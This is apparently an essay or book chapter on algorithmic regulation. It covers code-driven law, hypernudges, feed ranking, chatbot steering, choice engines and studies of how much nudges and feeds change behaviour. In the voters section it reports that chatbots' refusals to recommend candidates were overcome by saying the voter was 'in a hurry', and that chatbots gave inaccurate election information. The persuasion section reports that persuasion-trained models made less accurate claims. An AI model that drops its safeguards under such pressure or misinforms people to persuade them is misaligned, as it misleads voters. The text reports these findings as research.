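*Code-Driven Law*, by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), is a better guide to the state's own programs. It compares law written as text with legal norms and policies written in computer code. Suppose a legislature enacts a statute that reduces a benefit for claimants who "live with a partner". An office then has to decide whether the phrase covers a woman whose former husband is sleeping on her sofa after an operation. If she disagrees with the office, a court decides what the phrase means.

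A programmer who automates a legal rule cannot leave its terms vague. If the rule mentions partners, she might define them as two adults who share an address for more than thirty nights. Her definition is an interpretation of the rule, and the program applies it to every claimant as soon as the office switches it on. In Hildebrandt's account, code-driven law combines enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke". These steps used to belong to different institutions that could check one another.

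In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt argues that ambiguity, which most programmers regard as a defect, is useful in law because it allows citizens to argue against the government's reading of a rule and judges to adapt an old rule to new circumstances. An independent court must then settle the argument, since people also need to know what the law requires of them.

One objection to such contrasts is that governments did similar things without machine learning. Speed bumps slowed drivers without a trial, forms reduced people's lives to categories, and bureaucracies watched and sorted the public. Ződi and Bódig make a version of this objection to Hildebrandt and two other legal scholars, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". They argue that these writers treat courtroom subjects, such as crime and contract, as the whole of law.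 Since the nineteenth century, states have added a mass of what Ződi and Bódig call compliance regulation, such as rules on which fire alarm a building must have. These rules specify in advance what people must do and leave little to argue about later, so code resembles them more than it resembles a criminal trial.

The objection is right about some of the supposed differences, because older devices had those features to a lesser extent and algorithms differ from them in degree. It is wrong about the features that no older device had, which are differences in kind.

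### Publication in advance

People can obey a law, or plan around it, only if they can find out what it is. A driver knows the speed limit. A benefit claimant can look up the statute, but not the risk score at which a fraud-detection program will stop her payment, even though somebody set that threshold before she applied. Such secrecy is not new. Tax offices can keep their audit criteria secret, with or without computers, because people who knew the criteria could use them to avoid an audit. Other means of steering behavior, such as most speed bumps, are in plain view.

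When a machine-learning program derives its own standard from examples, the agency using it may have no rule to publish, because nobody ever formulated one. An experienced inspector's hunch is also unwritten, but it affects only the cases she handles. Customs can be unwritten too, though the people who follow them usually know what they require. A learned standard can apply to a whole country without anyone having stated it, even privately. This seems to be a difference in kind, not just in the amount of secrecy.

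### Equal application

Lucy holds that modern law treats the people it addresses as identical abstract beings and judges them all by the same general standards, and that control by technology does neither. This is too sweeping. An interlock with a single threshold is as uniform as any statute, and a speed camera is probably more even-handed than a traffic officer who recognises the driver.

Some algorithmic systems treat each person differently. In Hildebrandt's example, the code of an insurance contract raises the premium once the car's sensors detect a certain level of fatigue or risky driving. The difference from older practice is large, but it is one of degree. Algorithms make it easy to draw much finer distinctions among many more people, but insurers charged young drivers more long before they had such sensors, and welfare offices have long adjusted payments to household income. Legislators,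 too, sometimes write rules for only a few parties. When Ződi and Bódig looked at the European Union's Digital Markets Act, it applied in practice to 22 services run by six companies.

### Room to disobey

The mother with the injured son can break a legal limit but not an interlock. Brownsword gives the example of golf carts that satellite positioning keeps on a set path. He concludes that such controls are no longer norms, because they make actions possible or impossible rather than guiding anyone's judgment about what to do. Ződi and Bódig answer that there is still a norm, but it binds the people who design, own and run the carts.

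Law forbids an action, while design can prevent it. This is a difference in kind, but algorithms didn't create it, since a locked gate also prevents people from entering. A speed bump is a poor example of prevention because a driver can still take it fast and pay for new suspension, much like breaking a law and paying the fine.

Software makes prevention selective. A gate across the road would stop sober drivers as well as drunk ones, so no government would use one against drink-driving, but a device that tests each driver makes prevention practical. Human guards could always be selective, one entrance at a time, so software differs from them only in degree, but it greatly enlarges the range of conduct that a regulator could make impossible. Most algorithmic systems don't make conduct impossible. A claimant can ignore the fraud program, and the feed's user can scroll on.

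### Officials' discretion

Written rules rarely fit every case, so legal systems leave some judgment to front-line officials. According to COHUBICOL's slides *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation* (2019), legality requires that these officials have discretion and answer for how they use it. Algorithmic decision-making moves that discretion to the system's developer.

Forms and manuals have been moving discretion upwards for generations. A points table, for example, leaves little discretion to the clerk and a lot to whoever drew it up. Software restricts clerks further, because they can write in the margin of a paper form but can't add a field to a digital one. It can also replace one idea of good practice with another. *Machine-learning algorithms in regulatory practice* (Lorenz, van Erp and Meijer, 2022) describes a hypothetical inspectorate whose rules allow an inspection when there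 are visible defects, but whose algorithm selects places with a history of violations. Inspectors who follow the algorithm may catch more offenders while breaking the rules that were supposed to make their visits legitimate. A manager's target could have the same effect, so the differences so far are of degree.

Lazar describes how Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, by having a model compare pairs of answers against a list of principles and then training on the results. The first list mixed clauses from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with clauses from Apple's terms of service, and did not rank them. For the most part, the model worked out what they required in each case. Lazar concludes that the model exercises power over users, alongside the company.

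A language model can apply a vague standard to a new case, which no form, manual or speed bump has ever done. This is a difference in kind, because discretion has moved from the developer to the program. It weakens a premise of Hildebrandt's argument, that a rule must lose its ambiguity before a computer can apply it. The premise holds for the thirty-night rule, but much less for a language model that an office instructs in ordinary words to find out whether a claimant lives with a partner.

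### Speed of change

Legislators usually introduce important changes gradually and publicly because, as Lazar notes, they depend on people complying voluntarily. The owner of a feed can change it for everyone overnight without anyone's cooperation. Governments can also act quickly, for example by emergency decree, so the difference in speed is only one of degree.

In *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017), Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken regard greater storage and processing capacity as an extension of existing control systems, but see a qualitative difference in programs that do much of their own updating. Market prices complicate this distinction because they also adjust constantly without anyone deciding on each change. However, a feed's updates all serve an objective its owner chose, whereas a market as a whole has no such goal. Continuous adjustment toward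 one party's goal without human decisions does appear to be new.

Hildebrandt objects that code "freezes the future". Her objection is compatible with code being quick to amend, because it concerns how a rule applies until someone changes it. A programmer could replace the thirty-night rule in an afternoon, but until she does, the program will count the convalescent on the sofa as a partner. A judge who met the case for the first time could see that the legislature never meant the rule to cover it. Hildebrandt doubts that machine learning solves the problem, because designers must still specify in advance how the system will respond to what it learns, and they can train it only on data from the past.

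### Contest in court

The claimant can still challenge the thirty-night rule in court. Hildebrandt says that the output of such systems remains open to challenge as long as they operate under the rule of law, and she expects that they could cause a surge in litigation from people they have misclassified. But while people can argue about what a written rule means before anyone is bound by an answer, once the rule is in code, the programmer has already chosen an answer for every claimant. Those who object must get it overturned case by case, perhaps after months without money.

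Paper bureaucracies did this too. An internal manual could define "partner" for every clerk in the country, and most claimants never appealed. As long as people can still appeal, then, governing by algorithm differs only in degree. It would differ in kind if a legislature enacted the code itself as the law, a possibility that Hildebrandt raises. A judge could then no longer find that the programmer had misread the statute, because there would be no separate text to compare with the program.

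## How AI systems steer people by arranging their choices

People are free to ignore navigation apps and feeds, which steer them through choice architecture. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, their wording and what happens if a person does nothing.

### The pension default

Choice architecture is older than computers, and the standard example is a workplace pension. Suppose a woman starts work at a firm that offers one. The firm could pay her whole wage to her unless she fills in a form to join, or it could put 3% of her wage into the pension unless she fills in a form to opt out. She has the same two options either way, and each form takes five minutes. But many people never get round to filling in forms, so more staff will save under the second arrangement.

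Danaher, who credits the idea to the economist Richard Thaler and others, explains that a firm that enrols its staff in a pension by default uses one bias to counter another. People give too much weight to the near future, so they save too little for old age. Someone may, for example, prefer 10 dollars tomorrow to 100 dollars in a year. But people also tend to stick with whatever is already in place, so staff who are enrolled by default tend to keep saving.

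Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this sort of change a nudge. They defined a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) adopts their definition. A tax break for savers is not a nudge because it changes incentives, and compulsory saving is not one because it removes the option not to save. Thaler and Sunstein also argued that no choice architecture is neutral. The firm has to do something with the wages of people who return no form, and paying those wages in full is also a default.

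Automatic enrolment in retirement plans has become ordinary policy in the United States. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, 40% of private industry workers participate in plans that use it, and a 2022 law requires it of most new workplace plans. The long-run gain seems modest, however. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 0.6% of income and says it is small because people change jobs and withdraw the money.

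### Hypernudges

The firm has to use the same default for everybody. Automatic saving may suit most of its staff but hurt someone with expensive debts, who ought to pay those off first. Sunstein has called this "the problem of heterogeneity", as the economist Stuart Mills recounts in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (2022). The firm also learns slowly, since it may check the results only once a year.

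Yeung argues that software has neither limit, because a hypernudge fits the individual and changes continuously as new data arrive. In her example, Google Maps, a driver who misses the suggested turn immediately gets a new suggestion based on her location and the traffic ahead. Google receives data on her movements, which it can store and use for other purposes. The program also adjusts her options to trends among all its users, so her route may change if two hundred other drivers slow down on the ring road.

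A hypernudge also relies on correlations that people could not have found by looking. Thaler designed a default to exploit a known bias, but a machine-learning program can steer people without a theory of their behaviour. It might find that users who look at two posts about moving house, and then open the app after midnight, are unusually likely to click on an advertisement for a loan. It can then show them the advertisement at that hour. Nobody at the company needs to know about the pattern or how those users feel.

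Yeung is also concerned about scale. A speed hump slows one or two vehicles at a time, while a single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

Mills argues that neither personalisation nor secrecy makes a hypernudge a distinct kind of nudge. Ordinary nudges can be personalised too. In one American study, researchers texted high school students about their financial aid applications, and a short computer script chose each message according to how far the student had got. Nor do nudges depend on secrecy, since several experiments have found that they still work when people know about them. Each instruction from Google Maps, taken alone, is an ordinary nudge. Mills therefore defines hypernudges by how the nudges are arranged, as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

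Taken literally, that definition would include the text messages, which also changed as students made progress. Mills excludes them because they changed periodically and depended on one kind of data, so his distinction is partly a matter of degree. But he is right that the system matters, because it can keep trying to steer someone after one attempt fails. A speed hump stops affecting a driver once she has crossed it, and Mills points out that officials don't pursue someone who declines to become an organ donor while getting a driving licence. A map app can prompt its user repeatedly, and a feed can offer another video when the first one doesn't work.

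Refusing any one of these suggestions takes almost no effort, so each passes the test of being easy to avoid. But the only way to refuse them all is to leave the service. That is easy with a map app, but not with Facebook if your friends arrange everything there. Anyone who examines the nudges one at a time will miss this difficulty.

### Inside a ranking system

Feeds, search engines and online shops steer people largely through order. Yeung observes that someone searching the web is free to look through hundreds of thousands of results, but will probably visit only those on the first page or two. A typical ranking program produces the order in a cycle:

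1. It logs what each user does, such as which posts she opens, how long she stays and which ones she hides.
2. For every post it could show her, it uses her records and other people's to predict how likely she is to respond in various ways.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It sorts the posts by score.
5. It observes what she does with the new order and adds this to the log.
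6. The company retrains the predictor on the enlarged log, and the cycle starts again.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one response, such as a click, and each *w* is the weight on that response. Mills gives a formula of the same form that uses quantities such as a post's likes and recency instead of probabilities.

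Suppose a company ranks two articles, A and B, and predicts whether a user will click on each one and whether the user will say in a survey that it was worthwhile.

| | Click | "Worthwhile" | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Article B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

If only clicks count, article A ranks first. If the company gives "worthwhile" a weight of 5, article B ranks first, because it scores 0.12 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.42, while A scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30. The two articles tie at 0.24 when the weight is 2, and B leads at any higher weight.

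Suppose also that ten million users see both articles, that the predictions are the same for all of them, and that top place adds five percentage points to an article's readership. The swap then gives B half a million more readers and A half a million fewer. Users can still read either article or neither, and each user's chance of reading B has risen by only five percentage points. Whoever chose the 5 didn't need to have an opinion about the articles, or even to know that they existed.

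Companies do change their weights. Mills reports that in 2018 Facebook started to favour comments and shares over simple likes.

Retraining can make such a change hard to undo. Suppose the original click figures came from a period when A was first and B second. After the swap, 15% of users click on A and 17% on B. A program retrained on these clicks without correcting for position will rate B as more attractive and keep it on top, even if the company sets the second weight back to 0. It will do so even though A's click rate would still be three percentage points higher than B's in the same position. Engineers can correct for position, or shuffle the order for a small share of users to measure how each article does in the other place.

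Users are then experimental subjects, and Mills counts this among the burdens of hypernudges. He thinks experiments are unavoidable because there is no obvious reason to use three signals instead of thirty, or to add them rather than multiply.

Some researchers have proposed letting users set the weights themselves, but Mills doubts this would give users much control. A user may know that "similarity to posts you have liked" counts for a quarter of the score without knowing how the program measures similarity. And if the program uses a hundred signals and lets her change only five, the company still chooses which ones.

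### How a chatbot steers

A chatbot makes similar choices within its answers. Suppose the difficult letter from the landlord announces a rent rise, and the tenant asks a chatbot what to do. It says she can negotiate, pay or move, but it lists negotiating first, gives two reasons for it and offers to draft the reply. She will probably negotiate. If a tribunal could have reduced the rent and the chatbot didn't mention it, she may never learn that she had that option.

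Leaving an option out of a chatbot's answer has more effect than ranking a post low in a feed, because the option doesn't appear at all, while people can still reach the nine-hundredth post by scrolling. She can still legally go to the tribunal, so the answer forbids nothing and still fits the definition of a nudge.

The reasons fit it less well, because a pension default works best on people who don't think about it, while giving people a reason encourages them to think. The tenant can ask herself whether her landlord would rather keep a reliable tenant than look for a new one, but she can't test reasons that the answer leaves out.

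A chatbot also responds to what she says next. If she says she hates confrontation, it can suggest a gentler letter or recommend moving after all. This makes the conversation a system of nudges much like the one Mills describes, except that she gives the feedback in words. If the chatbot refuses to help, that can steer her too, because she may go elsewhere for advice or give up.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in ten thousand of them asked for advice on the same question in a given week, 120,000 people would get their answers from one company's models.

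### Chatbots and voters

Journalists and researchers tested several of these points before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a case of direct recommendation involving Taylor, a liberal Democrat who was torn about a mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. She asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to find progressive groups' views and help her vote strategically. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races, and advised her to back the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. Claude did not trick Taylor, since she had asked for strategy, but its advice narrowed her choice to one candidate.

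NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommend candidates to voters, although most decline at first. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises NPR's test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots initially refused to recommend anyone. Telling them that the voter was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative. None did so for the independent, who cared most about the cost of living.

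The refusals therefore had the odd effect of leaving the independent without a list to take to the polls, while partisans who persisted got one. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* also describes chatbots that say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate, and proposes independent audits of the advice.

The test used only three invented voters in one state, so it can show that refusals sometimes fail, but not how often. OpenAI told NPR that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude had presented its two lists as answers to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of its American conversations in one September week. The company also said it had updated Claude's default instructions to improve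 its answers to these requests. That kind of change alters the choice architecture for everyone who uses the website, much as a new ranking weight does in a feed.

Factual errors can redirect voters without anyone intending it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, of 151,872 answers from seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy varied more by service than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly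 used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said a comparison with the website gave similar results.

The wording and language of a question also affected the answer. When researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of the citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%. Voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

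Sometimes the list of options was itself wrong. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that was not on the ballot. Such errors often came from websites that appeared to be partly the work of AI. NPR found that campaigns and influence operations write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. People outside the company that runs a chatbot therefore also help arrange the voter's choices.

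### Choice engines

Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, thinks governments should put this kind of influence to good use through "choice engines", AI systems that the law would authorise or require to help consumers choose. They would supply missing information and correct for biases that lead people to harm their future selves (he calls these harms "internalities"). Because consumers care about different things, he insists on a high degree of freedom of choice. But he also says that choice engines might take account of harm to others, and might nudge consumers to do the same, or go beyond nudging and require it.

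Suppose a woman is choosing between two cars. One costs $24,000 and uses $2,200 of fuel a year, and the other costs $27,000 and uses $1,400. A website that sorts by price puts the first car on top. A choice engine that adds ten years of fuel puts the second on top, because its total is $41,000 and the first car's is $46,000. She may well be grateful for this, because few people do the sum when buying a car.

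If she plans to keep the car for only three years, however, the first one is $600 cheaper, leaving resale value aside, and the engine's recommendation was bad. A better engine would prompt her to enter how long she plans to keep the car. As with the pension, someone would still have to choose the default for when she doesn't answer.

A choice engine is built much like any other ranking system and differs mainly in its aim. This makes it easy to abuse, because a dealer could offer what looks like the same service but adjust the ranking to favor options that earn him a higher commission. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, acknowledges that self-interested actors might use such systems to exploit the ignorance and biases the systems were supposed to correct.

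Sunstein's latest statement of the idea, *Liberal AI* (2026), connects it to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because of what choosers know. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* responds that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". If a machine can identify better options than people can, their knowledge becomes a weaker reason to leave the choice to them, even if the machine never removes an option. Showing that a nudge helps someone also doesn't settle whether it wrongs them.

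### Public bodies

Governments have taken up nudging enthusiastically, though mostly in simple forms. The field has traditionally produced small changes, such as a better-worded letter. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team began work in 2010. Algate and Richardson report in *Behavioural public policy* that the number of bodies doing similar work worldwide rose from 201 in 2018 to 631 in 2024.

bidt's *Nudge Units and Data-driven Nudging*, from a German institute for research on digital transformation, describes a more personal attempt. In 2018 the city of Durham, North Carolina, worked with large employers to email people maps of the walking, cycling and bus routes from their own homes to work. The emails listed the likely savings on petrol and included slogans such as "Driving downtown is so 2017". Six months later, employees in the pilot were 12% more likely to use alternatives to driving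 than those outside it. If that is a relative figure, as the wording suggests, and 20 in 100 of the others left their cars at home, then 22 or 23 in 100 of the participants did.

bidt treats "data-driven nudging" and "hypernudging" as the same thing. But a map in an email doesn't change when its reader drives to work anyway, so by Yeung's standard the Durham maps were ordinary nudges with a home address added. The institute found that public bodies had not used data-driven nudging widely, partly because some countries lack the computer systems for it and partly because of doubts about its legitimacy. The British team had nonetheless added data scientists in 2017, and OECD's *AI in Government* describes AI tools in behavioural work across government, along with a risk of manipulative outcomes.

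A government that wanted to hypernudge would have an advantage over most companies, because people often have no choice about giving it their data. An unemployment office, for example, could predict which claimants are likely to misreport their hours and show a reminder about honesty only to them. Claimants would then fill in different forms without knowing it.

### Agents that choose for their users

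A chatbot can recommend a train, but an AI agent can also buy the ticket. At its September 2026 event, OpenAI introduced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". Such an agent might book a woman's train every month when she visits her mother. It would compare the trains, choose one and pay, and she might never see the alternatives. Each booking would stand unless she cancelled it, so it would be a default like the pension plan, but the agent would set a new one each month.

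*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that designers of personal AI should build systems that help people look for the truth themselves and reach their own judgments, instead of arranging options to produce a preferred choice. On this view, an assistant might ask a voter which issue matters most to her and what would change her mind before naming a candidate. That makes sense for a vote, but for the monthly train it would mostly defeat the purpose, since she uses the agent to avoid thinking about timetables.

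## How much algorithmic steering changes what people do and think

When a benefits office stops a payment, the claimant clearly loses money. The influence of defaults, feeds and chatbots is less certain because people can ignore them. People who object that a feed manipulates its users' opinions assume that it changes those opinions, and people who hope that choice engines will help buyers choose better cars assume that the engines change what buyers choose. Researchers have tested for such influence in hundreds of trials of ordinary nudges and in far fewer trials of feeds and chatbots.

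### Ordinary nudges

Nudge trials measure many kinds of behaviour, from what people eat to whether they pay their fines, so researchers who combine them convert the results to a common scale such as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the average outcomes of the nudged and control groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much outcomes vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that about 67% of nudged people do better than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

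*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies covering over two million participants. It found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45, which later papers quote as 0.43. Changing the structure of the options, for example by setting a default, worked better than giving people information or helping them stick to their intentions. The paper also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

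Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the data by averaging many statistical models of how results might have gone missing, giving most weight to the models that best predicted the data.

| Type of nudge | Average *d* before correction | After correction | Bayes factor for no average effect |
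|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.8 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are if the average effect is zero than if it isn't. For all nudges together it is close to 1, so the data fit both possibilities about equally well. "No evidence for nudging" is therefore literally correct, but it is easy to misread as evidence that nudging fails. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence of a zero average effect only for information nudges. The result is undecided for structure nudges, which matter most for algorithms because ranking programs work by arranging options. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect for structure rose to 0.23.

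Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They thought defaults, however, could have large and consistent effects. Even the effects of defaults can shrink over time, as the gains from automatic pension saving do.

Many nudges could also work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, yet the corrected models imply that nearly half of all nudges backfire. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring.

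This is a good objection to the near-zero average. But the blog's alternative, an average of 0.37 for positive results alone, is less useful to a government because an official choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed.

### Journals and nudge units

Publication bias matters much less when researchers can get every trial, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the full records of two American nudge units, one working with the federal government and the other mainly with cities. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals, covering about half a million. The journal nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, from a base of 17.2%.

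Some of the journal results were unreliable. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson traced the three largest effects to a paper on a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee told shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands. The organic share of banana sales supposedly rose from 25% to 76%. The study compared these sales with the previous week's, so shoppers were not randomly assigned to the control condition. Leaving out this paper reduces the journals' average effect from 8.7 points to 6.4.

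Most of the remaining gap probably comes from small samples combined with selective publication. The median journal nudge had 484 people in its treatment group. With a control group of the same size and the journals' average base rate of 26%, a difference has to reach about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect is one point, any study of that size that finds a significant benefit must overestimate the effect more than fivefold. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers write up and publish only about a tenth of the trials that find nothing significant. The nudge units' median treatment group had 10,006 people, enough to detect an effect of about one point.

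In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often spoke to people in person or redesigned the choice, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. The 1.4-point figure also excludes defaults, which the units had tested in only one trial.

Research on environmental behaviour has a similar pattern. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from this research in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. Trials with fewer than 100 people per group had an average effect of 0.34 in the desired direction, compared with 0.14 in trials with 100 to 500 people per group and 0.03 in larger ones. The average for all 144 estimates, corrected for bias, was zero. But the result was inconclusive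 when the team removed the models that treat the link between small samples and large effects as a sign of bias. Small trials might have larger effects partly because researchers can do more for each participant.

*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) gives the most comprehensive estimate, covering financial incentives and training as well as nudges. It combined 269 meta-analyses of 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 afterwards, with a lot of unexplained variation.

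A typical government letter or reminder therefore seems to change what one or two people in a hundred do. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge. If so, nudges mostly help people do what they already meant to do, so they are less useful for manipulation than the early results suggested.

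### Feeds

The largest experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the American election of 2020. Meta, which owns both, worked with academics who controlled the analysis, and it could not block their results. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the ranked feed to one that put the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. After three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party had not changed significantly.

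However, the new order gave users more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. These changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For the treatment group, they ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These sources made up 36% of the treatment group's feed, compared with 54% of the control group's. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably over three months, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

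Both teams weakened an algorithm that their participants had already been using, perhaps for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether introducing an algorithm has a different effect from removing one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the study.

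Switching off the ranked feed made no significant difference to the political attitudes of people who had started on it. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not change their party loyalties or their feelings about the other party.

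The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and those who had switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts if they went back to the chronological feed. The team compared the chronological feeds participants would have seen after the experiment, and the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for those who had tried the algorithm.

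This is probably the most important result on feeds, because it makes the Facebook and Instagram trials less reassuring than they seemed. If an algorithm has already influenced people, switching it off will not reveal how much. But only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and most of them had presumably chosen it, since the ranked feed was the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not rule out differences in personality. The effect also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform under one owner. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is also at the limit of what the Facebook trial could exclude, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest.

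Other researchers have reordered feeds without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had 1,256 users of X install a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

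Afterwards, the team asked how warmly participants felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Users who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as the shift in American attitudes over three years. The estimates are imprecise, though, since the plausible range for the warming is 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, but the effect on emotions was no longer significant in the survey after the trial.

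The reordering by Piccardi and colleagues had a measurable effect on feelings about the other party, whereas X's own algorithm had none in 2023. The findings are compatible because the reordering cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while X's algorithm made conservative posts only about three percentage points more common. A feed can apparently influence how people feel about their opponents if someone designs it to, even when the existing feed does not.

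The effect also seems to extend beyond one week and one platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with the usual feeds, over six months of the 2024 election period. The alternatives reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. The experiment required a browser extension, which 17,095 people installed but only 9,386 kept for at least a week. The results therefore describe desktop users willing to let researchers rearrange their feeds, and may not hold for people who mostly use social media on their phones.

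### Conversational AI

A feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new argument in reply to each objection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The experiments compared several ways of making the models more persuasive.

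Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These gains are relative, so if a conversation would otherwise have moved someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would make that about 15. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less.

The small contribution of personalisation is evidence against one fear about hypernudges, that their power comes mainly from knowing each person's weaknesses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a chatbot already adapts to what a user types, so a profile of the user may add little. A feed gets no such messages from its users and may depend more on the records it holds on them.

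The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive worked by getting them to produce more information quickly and use it strategically, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. Training a chatbot only to win arguments is therefore likely to produce one that misinforms people, even if nobody asks it to lie. This is worse than the errors in chatbots' voting advice, which didn't become more common as a result of someone pursuing a goal.

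*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Earlier systems had been about as persuasive as the average person and could not match professional debaters. The contest was in writing, where AI has an advantage because it can produce facts instantly, and champion debaters train to speak.

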